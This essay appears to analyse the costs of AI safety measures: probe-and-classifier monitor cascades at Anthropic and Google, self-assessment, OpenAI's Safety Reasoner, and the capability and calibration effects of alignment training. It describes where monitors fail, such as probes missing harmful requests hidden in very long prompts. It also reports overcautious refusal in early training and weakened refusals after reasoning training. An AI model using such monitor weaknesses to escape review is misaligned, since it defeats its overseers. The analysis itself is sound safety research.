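1. As the main model processes each token, every layer produces a list of activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results, which gives a score for how harmful the exchange looks at that point.
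2. The system keeps a running average of the scores, so that one odd token can't set it off. This requires storing only a single number between tokens.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other model gets involved.
4. If the average crosses the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
5. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is high enough.

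The probe can be very sensitive because crossing its threshold doesn't cause a refusal. A false alarm at that stage uses some computation, but the user need not notice. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the probe passed on would have made refusals about 110 times as common.

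Training a probe to judge unfinished answers takes care because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to tokens the probe already rated as more harmful, so that harmless openings hardly counted. They also trained the probe on every layer, because probes using fewer layers did worse. On a set of about 7,000 test exchanges, the resulting probe beat the small classifier it was meant to replace and almost matched the Haiku-sized one, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

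A probe that reads every layer adds very little computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer performs about 377,000 operations per token. A guard with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. The main model in the example, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, performs about 54 billion, so the probe adds roughly 0.0007% to the main model's computation.

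Cunningham and colleagues give the cost of each design relative to their version of the 2025 system:

| Design | Relative compute cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

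These numbers are consistent with the claim that the probe uses almost no computation. If 27.8 is 0.43*c*, then *c* is about 64, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5. That equals all the computation reported for the final system, so the probe's share is too small to show in these figures.

The probe accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 3.5. The compute needed to run the large classifier on all traffic had already dropped from 150 to about 64, because the researchers moved to newer models and improved the serving software. They report that step as a factor of 3, but their table implies about 2.3. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier accounts for the remaining factor of 18.

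Testers trying to break each system found serious weaknesses least often in the one that used the least compute. The testing conditions changed somewhat between designs, but there is no sign that Anthropic saved compute by weakening protection.

### From relative cost to overhead

The table compares the compute used by different guards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of the main model's if the company applied the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead gives a similar figure, 0.8%, but this agreement is only limited support for the estimate because the two calculations involve different main models.

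The overhead estimate is for Opus, Anthropic's large model, but the trial ran on the mid-sized Sonnet. By the formula above, the same guard takes up a larger share of a smaller model's computation. If another model needed a fifth as much computation as Opus, the overhead would be about 5%. This might help explain why Amodei, writing in the same month, put classifiers at nearly 5% of inference costs in some models. He gave no breakdown, though, and older or additional classifiers would explain his figure equally well.

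The extra computation, which averages 1%, is also very unevenly distributed. Using the 23.7% figure again, an exchange that reaches the large classifier uses about 15% more computation, while the roughly 19 in 20 exchanges that never reach it use almost no extra. In this system, the premise that safety needs extra computation at every answer is true only of the probe's few hundred thousand operations.

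The reported drop in refusals is more doubtful than the reported drop in compute. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which implies a starting rate of 0.38%, but that figure was a difference of 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. In the table above, the rebuilt 2025 system refuses 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third, and both intermediate designs refuse less than the final one. This comparison is also imperfect, because the rebuilt system had newly set thresholds. It is safer to conclude that the final system flags about one request in 2,000 and that the original probably flagged far fewer than its headline figure suggests.

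Some of those flagged requests were presumably harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on false alarms. The figure also comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the system recorded its decisions on real traffic without enforcing them.

### Probes at Google

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on another kind of danger, requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because they can look almost identical to ordinary security work. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language-model classifiers, and the results informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini.

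Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears exchanges that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. In Anthropic's design, the large classifier reviews even the exchanges that the probe scores highest.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of this kind made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of cases. The error bars are wide and overlap for most of the points compared, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade is far cheaper and about as accurate than that it is more accurate.

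A probe alone did slightly worse than the best language models. The probe the researchers selected had a weighted error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This rate counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe used almost no compute, yet it did better than the smaller Flash Lite model, which scored 3.71%.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Some test prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere in them. A simple probe that averages its score over all the tokens missed 99% of these requests, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average over such a long prompt. Training a more sophisticated probe on long prompts cut the misses to about 1% but took 22 times as much compute. The researchers then found a solution that needed less compute. They trained a probe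 on short prompts and had it average its score over only ten neighbouring tokens at a time, keeping the highest average. That probe missed 3%.

A developer does this training once, and running the probe takes negligible compute. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and outsiders can't verify how well the probes work on live traffic. The claim that they take little compute is easier to believe, since anyone can count the operations.

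### Self-assessment

Cascades save money by using only a probe to check most conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) described another approach, in which the model reviews the conversation it has just had.

The saving depends on the *KV cache*, which serving systems already keep. When a model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, which attention uses to process later tokens. The cache stores these lists so that the model doesn't have to process the entire conversation again for each new token. When the model finishes an answer, the cache contains everything it needs to continue the conversation, including to process a question about the conversation itself.

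After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the exchange. Users see neither the instruction nor Claude's reply, which states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The reply also gives a one-sentence reason.

In the formula for guards, *g*/*m* is now 1, a high value, but *r* is tiny. Suppose the instruction and the assessment together take 80 tokens, and each turn of the conversation adds 4,000 tokens of request, reasoning and answer. The overhead is then 2%. A separate guard of the same size reading the same text would add 100%, and one a tenth of the size would add 10%. These token counts are only illustrative, and the overhead is larger in short chats. If a turn adds 400 tokens, the same 80 tokens add 20%.

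Because the assessor is the same model it monitors, it grows automatically, and Zhang and colleagues report that its assessments improve as the models do. This largely answers the concern that guards must grow along with the models they monitor.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can be wrong, so they don't count harmful conversations that both systems missed. However, Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that their other methods missed.

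BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment flags conversations for further investigation, and that Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards to stop harmful answers. Self-assessment therefore uses compute on top of what the classifiers use. It has run since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic. Its 1% false-positive rate would be terrible if it blocked conversations, since that is 20 times the cascade's 0.05% refusal rate. The token count omits the work of investigating flagged conversations, which could be considerable at 1% of a very large number of harmless conversations.

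### OpenAI's 16 per cent

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That share is equivalent to an overhead of about 19%, which is much higher than the overheads of 1 or 2% above and not far below the 23.7% from Anthropic earlier that year.

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner reads a written policy along with the content and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples and is not given the policy behind the labels. Safety Reasoner uses more compute because it has to process the policy and then generate its reasoning token by token, which is the slow, compute-intensive part of running a language model. But OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 120 billion and 20 billion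 parameters, are open versions of the same approach.

The 16% figure is a peak. OpenAI often launches models with strict policies and a relatively large amount of safety computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks in practice. It didn't name the launches or say what it counted in "total compute". The figure may not describe a chatbot, because Safety Reasoner also checks the output of image generators and of Sora 2, OpenAI's video model. It also covers only safety reasoning, so any smaller classifiers would add to the total.

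OpenAI also uses cascades. For topics such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. But a two-stage design doesn't guarantee an overhead of 1%. In the formula *p* + *f* × *c*, *c* is large for a reviewer that writes out its reasoning, and *f* may be larger when the first stage selects an entire topic rather than signs of misuse. OpenAI doesn't publish either value.

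OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks, even though gpt-oss-safeguard uses more compute. Part of the 16% therefore goes toward being able to change the rules quickly. A developer willing to wait for retraining could avoid some of that compute, but would respond more slowly to new kinds of misuse.

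### Delay

Users notice waiting more readily than computation, and how long a safety check makes them wait depends on when it runs as well as how much it computes. A guard that must approve a request before the main model starts to write adds its full running time to the wait, even if the guard is small. A guard that reads the answer while the main model writes it adds a delay only if it can't keep up. A check that runs after the user has received the answer adds no delay.

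Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches as it appears. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner *asynchronously*, which means the user doesn't have to wait for it, though OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe. Much of the 16% might therefore cause no delay, but a user may see part of an unsafe answer before the system stops it.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures how long a probe takes to run. The probe monitors agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, by comparing the model's activations with a single stored direction. The comparison takes 0.019 to 0.022 milliseconds when the activations are already available. A model generating 50 tokens per second spends 20 milliseconds on each token, so making the comparison for every token would slow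 it by about 0.1%.

The researchers' actual test set-up was much slower because the monitor processed the text again instead of reusing the agent's activations. They present this set-up as an upper bound. The test used open models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. It doesn't show how a commercial system behaves under load or how long the wait is when a probe passes an exchange to a larger classifier.

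Operation counts also leave out memory. A separate guard has to stay loaded on the hardware even when it receives no traffic. The monitor in this test needs one list of numbers, with 4,096 entries for the smaller model and 5,120 for the larger.

### Rules in the model's own reasoning

The methods described so far don't change what the main model does. The model can also use its own tokens for safety, especially if it is a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

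OpenAI trains its reasoning models with *deliberative alignment*, a method it introduced in 2024. The models learn the company's safety policies during training and then reason about what those policies require for a particular request. OpenAI says the method improves significantly on its earlier safety training and has made its reasoning models safer in several respects than earlier models.

Because the model has learned the policies, it doesn't need to read them at every request. But it may spend tokens recalling and applying them. The average overhead is

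(fraction of requests that prompt such reasoning) × (extra tokens / usual tokens).

If a typical request takes 2,000 tokens and 5% of requests prompt the model to spend 200 extra tokens reasoning about safety, the overhead is 0.5%, compared with 10% if every request does. The overhead therefore depends mostly on what the model does with harmless requests, which make up nearly all the traffic. Considering a weapons policy before answering a cooking question wastes computation. If the model considers that policy only when someone asks about a topic like nerve agents, it uses very little extra computation and may even save some, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer.

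OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for these extra tokens. The right way to measure them is to give the same harmless requests to a helpful-only reasoning model and to the same model after safety training, then compare the lengths of their reasoning. Comparing a reasoning model with its non-reasoning predecessor wouldn't isolate the tokens spent on safety, because most of the extra tokens would go toward solving the user's problem. Deliberative alignment is a plausible way for the premise to be true, but the announcement doesn't establish whether the extra computation is closer to 0.5% or 10%.

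### Rules in the prompt

A developer can also write the rules into the *system prompt*, the text that a model receives before every conversation. Askell and colleagues' 4,600-word prompt was an early example, and its length shows why the method has a reputation for being wasteful. Suppose the rules take 5,000 tokens, a user's request takes 500 and the answer takes another 500. If the model processes the rules again for each request, it handles 6,000 tokens instead of 1,000, an overhead of about 500%.

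The KV cache avoids most of this computation. The rules are the same every time and come before anything the user writes, so the system can process them once, store the keys and values, and reuse them. *ASAP* (2026), a paper on automating machine-learning experiments, applies this method to a model that judges many candidates using the same long instructions. The model processes the instructions once, then only the new tokens for each candidate. The same method would work for safety rules shared by millions of conversations, if the opening text is identical. Putting the user's name at the top would prevent this reuse, because the keys and values for everything after the name would depend on it.

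Caching doesn't make a long prompt free, since each new token still has to consult the stored ones. For every stored token, each layer compares the new token with a key and adds in a value, which together take about four operations for each number in the layer's internal list. Consider a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers. Consulting 5,000 stored tokens takes

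4 × 5,000 × 8,192 × 80 ≈ 13 billion operations

for each new token, on top of the usual 140 billion. The overhead is about 9%. A more modest 500 tokens of safety rules would add about 1%. Many models restrict attention in some layers to nearby text, which would lower both figures.

Training the rules into the weights, as Askell and colleagues did with their prompt, removes even this computation but makes the rules harder to change. A company that revises its policy every week might reasonably keep the newest rules in a cached prompt and train the settled ones into the model.

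## Capability scores before and after alignment training

The third premise is that users end up with a less capable system. Anthropic and OpenAI checked this several times between 2021 and 2023 by giving models the same tests before and after training them as assistants. Their results were mixed, and much of the training they evaluated had little to do with safety.

### A polite prompt

In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested a long prompt and models trained to imitate its effect, but they did not test training on human feedback. On the programming problems, small models lost points and large ones gained. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and the training to imitate it lowered accuracy a little at every model size. This loss is hard to interpret because the format of the test affected the scores much more than the prompt did.

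None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt shows the assistant resisting a harmful request. Models given the prompt still produced less toxic text and often avoided harmful behaviour, but the experiment measured whether a courteous, accurate manner reduced their capability. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment methods might still reduce it.

### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

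*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters trained on human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers. The training used about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

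The contractors liked the result. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Yet scores on several standard tests fell. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | Same, with pretraining text mixed in |
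|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the repair. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text, so that it maximised

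E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))] + γ E[log π(*z*)].

Here *r* is the score that the reward model gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*, π is the model in training, π₀ is the supervised model it started from, and *z* is a passage of pretraining text. The β term penalises the model for drifting from π₀, and γ sets how much the pretraining text counts. In tests on the smallest model, raising β alone to 100 times its default still left the reading scores below GPT-3's and significantly reduced the reward.

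Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning doubled its training time, but the total compute was still small. Training the largest InstructGPT this way took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), and the supervised stage took 4.9. The 60 petaflop/s-days are about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. That is well below Leike's estimate of 5 to 20%, presumably because his estimate covered the whole development cost and not just compute.

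Adding pretraining text recovered much more of the loss on some tests than on others, and the pattern suggests that part of the original loss came from answer format rather than ability. Without worked examples, the pretraining text recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. But the supervised model had already dropped to 15.8 on that test before any reinforcement learning, and with worked examples it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3. A model that had lost the ability to read a paragraph and do arithmetic wouldn't regain it from four examples. More likely, the contractors' demonstrations had trained it to answer in sentences. DROP's scoring counts words shared with a reference answer such as "25 to 44", so every extra word lowers the score. Format can't explain the whole loss, though, because reinforcement learning on its own still left SQuADv2 about 18 points down with worked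 examples in the prompt.

With worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model lost more points than either smaller model on all four tests when OpenAI left pretraining text out of the alignment training. On SQuADv2, it lost 17.8 points, compared with 10.8 for the smallest model.

InstructGPT is the best-known example of an alignment tax, but OpenAI did not train it to refuse harmful requests. The training put helpfulness first and allowed the model to comply with them. When researchers told the largest models to be biased, InstructGPT scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity and GPT-3 scored 0.29. The alignment tax therefore came from teaching the model to follow instructions, and a model trained only to be helpful would have it too.

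### Larger models that gained

The following month Anthropic published a study that did include harmlessness, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to models and chose between two answers at each turn. Workers seeking help chose the better answer, while workers trying to provoke the model chose the more harmful one. Anthropic then trained the models to avoid answers like the harmful ones.

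Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models scored much lower after alignment training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed about the same when it also contained worked examples. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA. Models first trained on a large body of Python code showed a similar pattern on programming problems, even though the human feedback contained hardly any code.

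The gain disappeared when prompts included worked examples. These examples show a base model what a correct answer should look like, which an assistant has already learned. The gain therefore probably came from the large models getting better at interpreting questions rather than learning more facts.

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises the capability of large models and concluded that the answer is almost categorically no. This seems to conflict with the InstructGPT results, where the largest model lost the most. Bai and colleagues suggest one possible reason: their feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT, and Bai and colleagues found larger reward models more robust.

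The choice of tests can also affect whether a developer reports a loss or a gain as typical. OpenAI's worst losses were in reading comprehension and translation, but Anthropic's seven tests included no translation and neither of OpenAI's two reading tests. On HellaSwag, which both companies used, OpenAI's largest model lost about 3 points from plain reinforcement learning and gained about 3 when the training also included pretraining text.

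### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI repeated the comparison on GPT-4, a much stronger model. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the model trained with human feedback averaged 74.0% (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). OpenAI took this to mean that post-training had not changed the model's capability much.

Scores on individual exams moved a lot more than the average:

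| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry olympiad (US local section) | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Chance could easily produce several of these differences, because the exams are short. The GRE percentages are consistent with a 40-question paper, on which the ten-point gain would be four answers, and the AP Biology loss is consistent with a single answer out of 60. The opposite changes in chemistry and art history may therefore not reflect interference from safety training.

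OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its method of collecting answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. That was a fair decision, but the comparison therefore covers only the format that disadvantages a base model least.

The stable average is good evidence that post-training as a whole didn't greatly reduce GPT-4's exam performance, but much weaker evidence about the effect of safety training. OpenAI would have found the same overall gain of 0.3 points if post-training did nothing to exam skills, or if helpfulness training added 3 points and refusal training removed 2.7.

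### Separating refusal from helpfulness

To tell these possibilities apart, a developer needs to score the base model, a helpful-only model and the released model on every test. OpenAI's table for GPT-4 includes the base and released models but not a helpful-only one, and outsiders can't supply that missing score for a closed model. If a developer publishes its training data and code, anyone with enough computing power can produce the helpful-only model by removing the safety examples and repeating the training.

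Bai and colleagues did train both kinds of assistant. Testers could provoke the helpful-only models into harmful answers far more easily than the models trained to be both helpful and harmless, which crowdworkers still rated as very helpful. This is reassuring, but it only compares people's preferences in conversation. The gains on the seven tests come from comparing models trained for both goals with base models, so they have the same flaw as the GPT-4 averages.

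The same study contains more direct evidence of a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained preference models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, on different mixtures of the two kinds of feedback. A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. A model that had learned nothing relevant to the other task would score 50%, so these models had learned something that was wrong for that task. This makes sense, since the more helpful answer to someone planning a robbery is usually the more harmful one.

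Larger networks handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger networks are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply a different standard to each. The drop in accuracy is in the preference model, which grades the answers, but the assistant learns from those grades.

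Some of the assistant's loss of helpfulness came from how Anthropic collected its data. In an early version, reinforcement learning optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, which would produce a model that was very hard to provoke but not very useful. A flat "I can't answer that" was easy to learn and scored well. Crowdworkers had always picked the worse of two answers, so the model could learn what to avoid but not what a good response to a harmful request looked like. The researchers wanted it to act more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps talks the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts, and planned to collect better data.

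These results are from 2022, and developers have changed their safety training considerably since then. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, dates from 2024. The results may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the present conflict between safety and capability. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the same safety data did far more damage when training could change all the weights, which is a good reason not to look for a single number. Models trained to reason at length may also have more capability to lose than those in any of these studies.

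### Calibration

A model could keep all its exam scores and still become less useful, if it stopped giving reliable signs of when it was wrong. A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 80% confidence turn out to be right 80% of the time. The standard measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), a study of chatbots trained on human feedback, sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and measures the accuracy in each bin. The error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers:

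ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|,

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Pretraining encourages calibration, because a network that predicts the next token does best when its probabilities match how often each token comes next. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) removes this incentive. The reward depends on whether people like the answer, so a model can get a higher reward by putting nearly all its probability on the answer they tend to like. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, describes pretrained models as often well calibrated and warns that models trained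 with RLHF may lose this calibration.

How well calibrated GPT-4 appears depends on how its confidence is measured. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. On questions where that probability averaged 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at similar probabilities. But *Just Ask for Calibration* reports that GPT-4's token probabilities were substantially worse calibrated than the probabilities it stated in words when asked. Rescaling the token probabilities, a common correction, did not close the gap. So even where training on preferences distorts the token probabilities, a user may be able to get a better estimate by asking the model how confident it is.

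Training can also target calibration directly. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way with reinforcement learning. In short biographies, its calibration error was lower than GPT-4's 0.282 with an ordinary prompt. Asking GPT-4 to express its uncertainty reduced its error to 0.210. If reinforcement learning can improve calibration in a small model, the damage in other models comes from what developers reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

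At least one new model is still overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives results for the small instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4, before any extra calibration training. On a modified set of HotpotQA questions, the model answered 30% correctly, with a calibration error of 0.46. The error was all overconfidence, so its average confidence must have been about 76%. On the easy questions it was right 55% of the time and about 96% confident.

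Expected calibration error (ECE) also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Gemma's confidence was far too high but still contained some information. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 74% of the time.

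None of these studies compares a helpful-only model with a safety-trained one, so they don't show directly which kind of training causes the overconfidence. Preference training in general seems the likelier cause, because it rewards a model for sounding sure about ordinary questions. It is hard to see why learning to refuse dangerous requests would make a model overconfident about medical questions, such as those on heart failure.

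### Variety of answers

A base model usually gives rather different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, while an assistant's answers vary less. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts that Kirk and colleagues, in work first released in 2023, found that models trained with RLHF produced less diverse output than models that had only had supervised training. Bai and colleagues had already run into the same effect when collecting feedback data. Their models' narrower answers could make the data repetitive, so they had crowdworkers use several versions of the model at once.

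Researchers have since tried to find out which stage of training is responsible for the loss of output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the Think and Instruct lines of models through the same three stages of post-training, which are supervised training, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) and reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. On average over 15 tasks, supervised training alone removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. DPO then removed more from the Instruct line, which had more diversity left after supervised training.

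The researchers attribute the larger loss in Think to its training answers, which resembled each other because they came from just two teacher models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed another 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct. The reward for correct answers concentrated the model on one successful method, and this cause, like the similarity of Think's training answers, is unrelated to safety.

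Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reached a different conclusion about the stages. Liu, an independent researcher, asked models 200 questions ten times each and grouped similar answers together. The measure is the percentage of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group:

| Model | Base | After supervised training | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 1.0% | – | 28.5% |
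| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | – | – | 5.5% |
| Zephyr | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | – | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Liu blames DPO, not supervised training. That conclusion relies on very few of the 200 questions, since 1.5% is three questions, 4.0% is eight and 0.5% is one. A model can also lose a lot of diversity without ever giving ten matching answers, so the two studies may be measuring different degrees of the same loss.

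There are other reasons to treat Liu's percentages with care. The models ran in a compressed form, with 4 bits per weight. With answers of up to 200 tokens, all ten answers matched on 8% of questions in a test of 50 questions and on 33.5% in a test of 200. Liu also reports that the percentage of questions with matching answers rose when the grouping rule required closer similarity, though it should have fallen. Still, Qwen's increase from 2 questions to 57 is too large for these problems to explain. If Qwen loses so much variety and Tulu so little, the loss depends on the training recipe and doesn't automatically follow from turning a model into an assistant.

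Less variety in a model's answers is a loss for fiction or brainstorming, but not for a question about the boiling point of water, provided the one answer is right. It also weakens a common way to detect mistakes, which is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This method fails if the answers nearly always agree, whether they are true or false. Liu found that in those cases the probabilities of individual tokens still contained a weak signal of the model's uncertainty.

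Lower variety also interferes with Leike's compute-equivalent tax, because extra tries can't regain a lost score if they all come out alike.

The evidence for a general collapse of creativity is more disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. The original study compared the similarity of answers to the same prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. But two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whichever models wrote them. With a fairer baseline, much of the effect disappeared, though some remained. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so at least part of what seems lost is still in the model.

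The evidence again points to post-training in general as the cause. Supervised imitation, preference training and rewards for correct mathematics each reduced variety in at least one model. Safety training probably reduces it further because refusals tend to sound alike, though users would hardly notice this outside sensitive subjects. Liu cites audits in which the moderation of commercial chatbots produced the same refusal every time. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared four methods of preference training on diversity, safety, factual accuracy and other qualities. No method was best at everything, but DPO was among the best at both factual accuracy and safety, which suggests that at least these two don't have to conflict.

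### The case for a negative tax

The early studies give good reasons to think the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that alignment training improves performance. Many people write as though the lowest possible tax were zero. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page, for instance, describes a scale from "No Tax", where alignment causes no loss of performance, to "Max Tax", where it causes a total loss.

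Users much preferred InstructGPT to a base model of the same size, and even to one a hundred times larger. On a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Bai and colleagues also found that their training made large models more truthful, and that the improvement grew with model size. They saw little reason to deploy a large model without such training.

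This evidence supports the view that alignment training, in the broad sense that includes helpfulness and honesty, has a negative tax, meaning that it improves capability. The usual reply is that the evidence doesn't show this for refusal training, because a careless competitor would copy the parts that customers pay for and leave out the refusals.

The reply seems right about refusal, but the possible tax it leaves is narrower than the word "alignment" suggests. Honesty is one of the three properties in Anthropic's definition of alignment, and a model that makes up fewer facts is both safer and better at its job. If careless developers copy honesty because it sells, competition is spreading some alignment instead of discouraging it.

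At best, these studies suggest that the remaining loss shrinks as models grow. Bai and colleagues' larger preference models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better, but training on harmlessness did not improve their judgments of helpfulness. This is unsurprising, because refusals mainly benefit people outside the conversation, and capability tests don't measure that benefit.

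## What safety training does to reasoning models

Anthropic and OpenAI ran their early comparisons on models that answered straight away. The best published evidence that safety training can reduce capability comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Developers teach this mainly by rewarding the model for correct answers to maths and programming problems, or by *distillation*, which means training it to imitate another model's written reasoning.

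### Reasoning training weakens earlier safety training

Developers often start reasoning training from an assistant that already refuses harmful requests, and the trained model refuses fewer of them. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant from Alibaba, with three reasoning models that other teams had built from it. They sent each model 1,000 prompts and had a moderation model judge the answers. The ordinary assistant gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60.4%, 50.7% and 29.5% of the time.

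Even harmless reasoning examples can pose this risk. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the problem in smaller Qwen models, using 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 146 of them, nearly all because a science text mentioned ricin.

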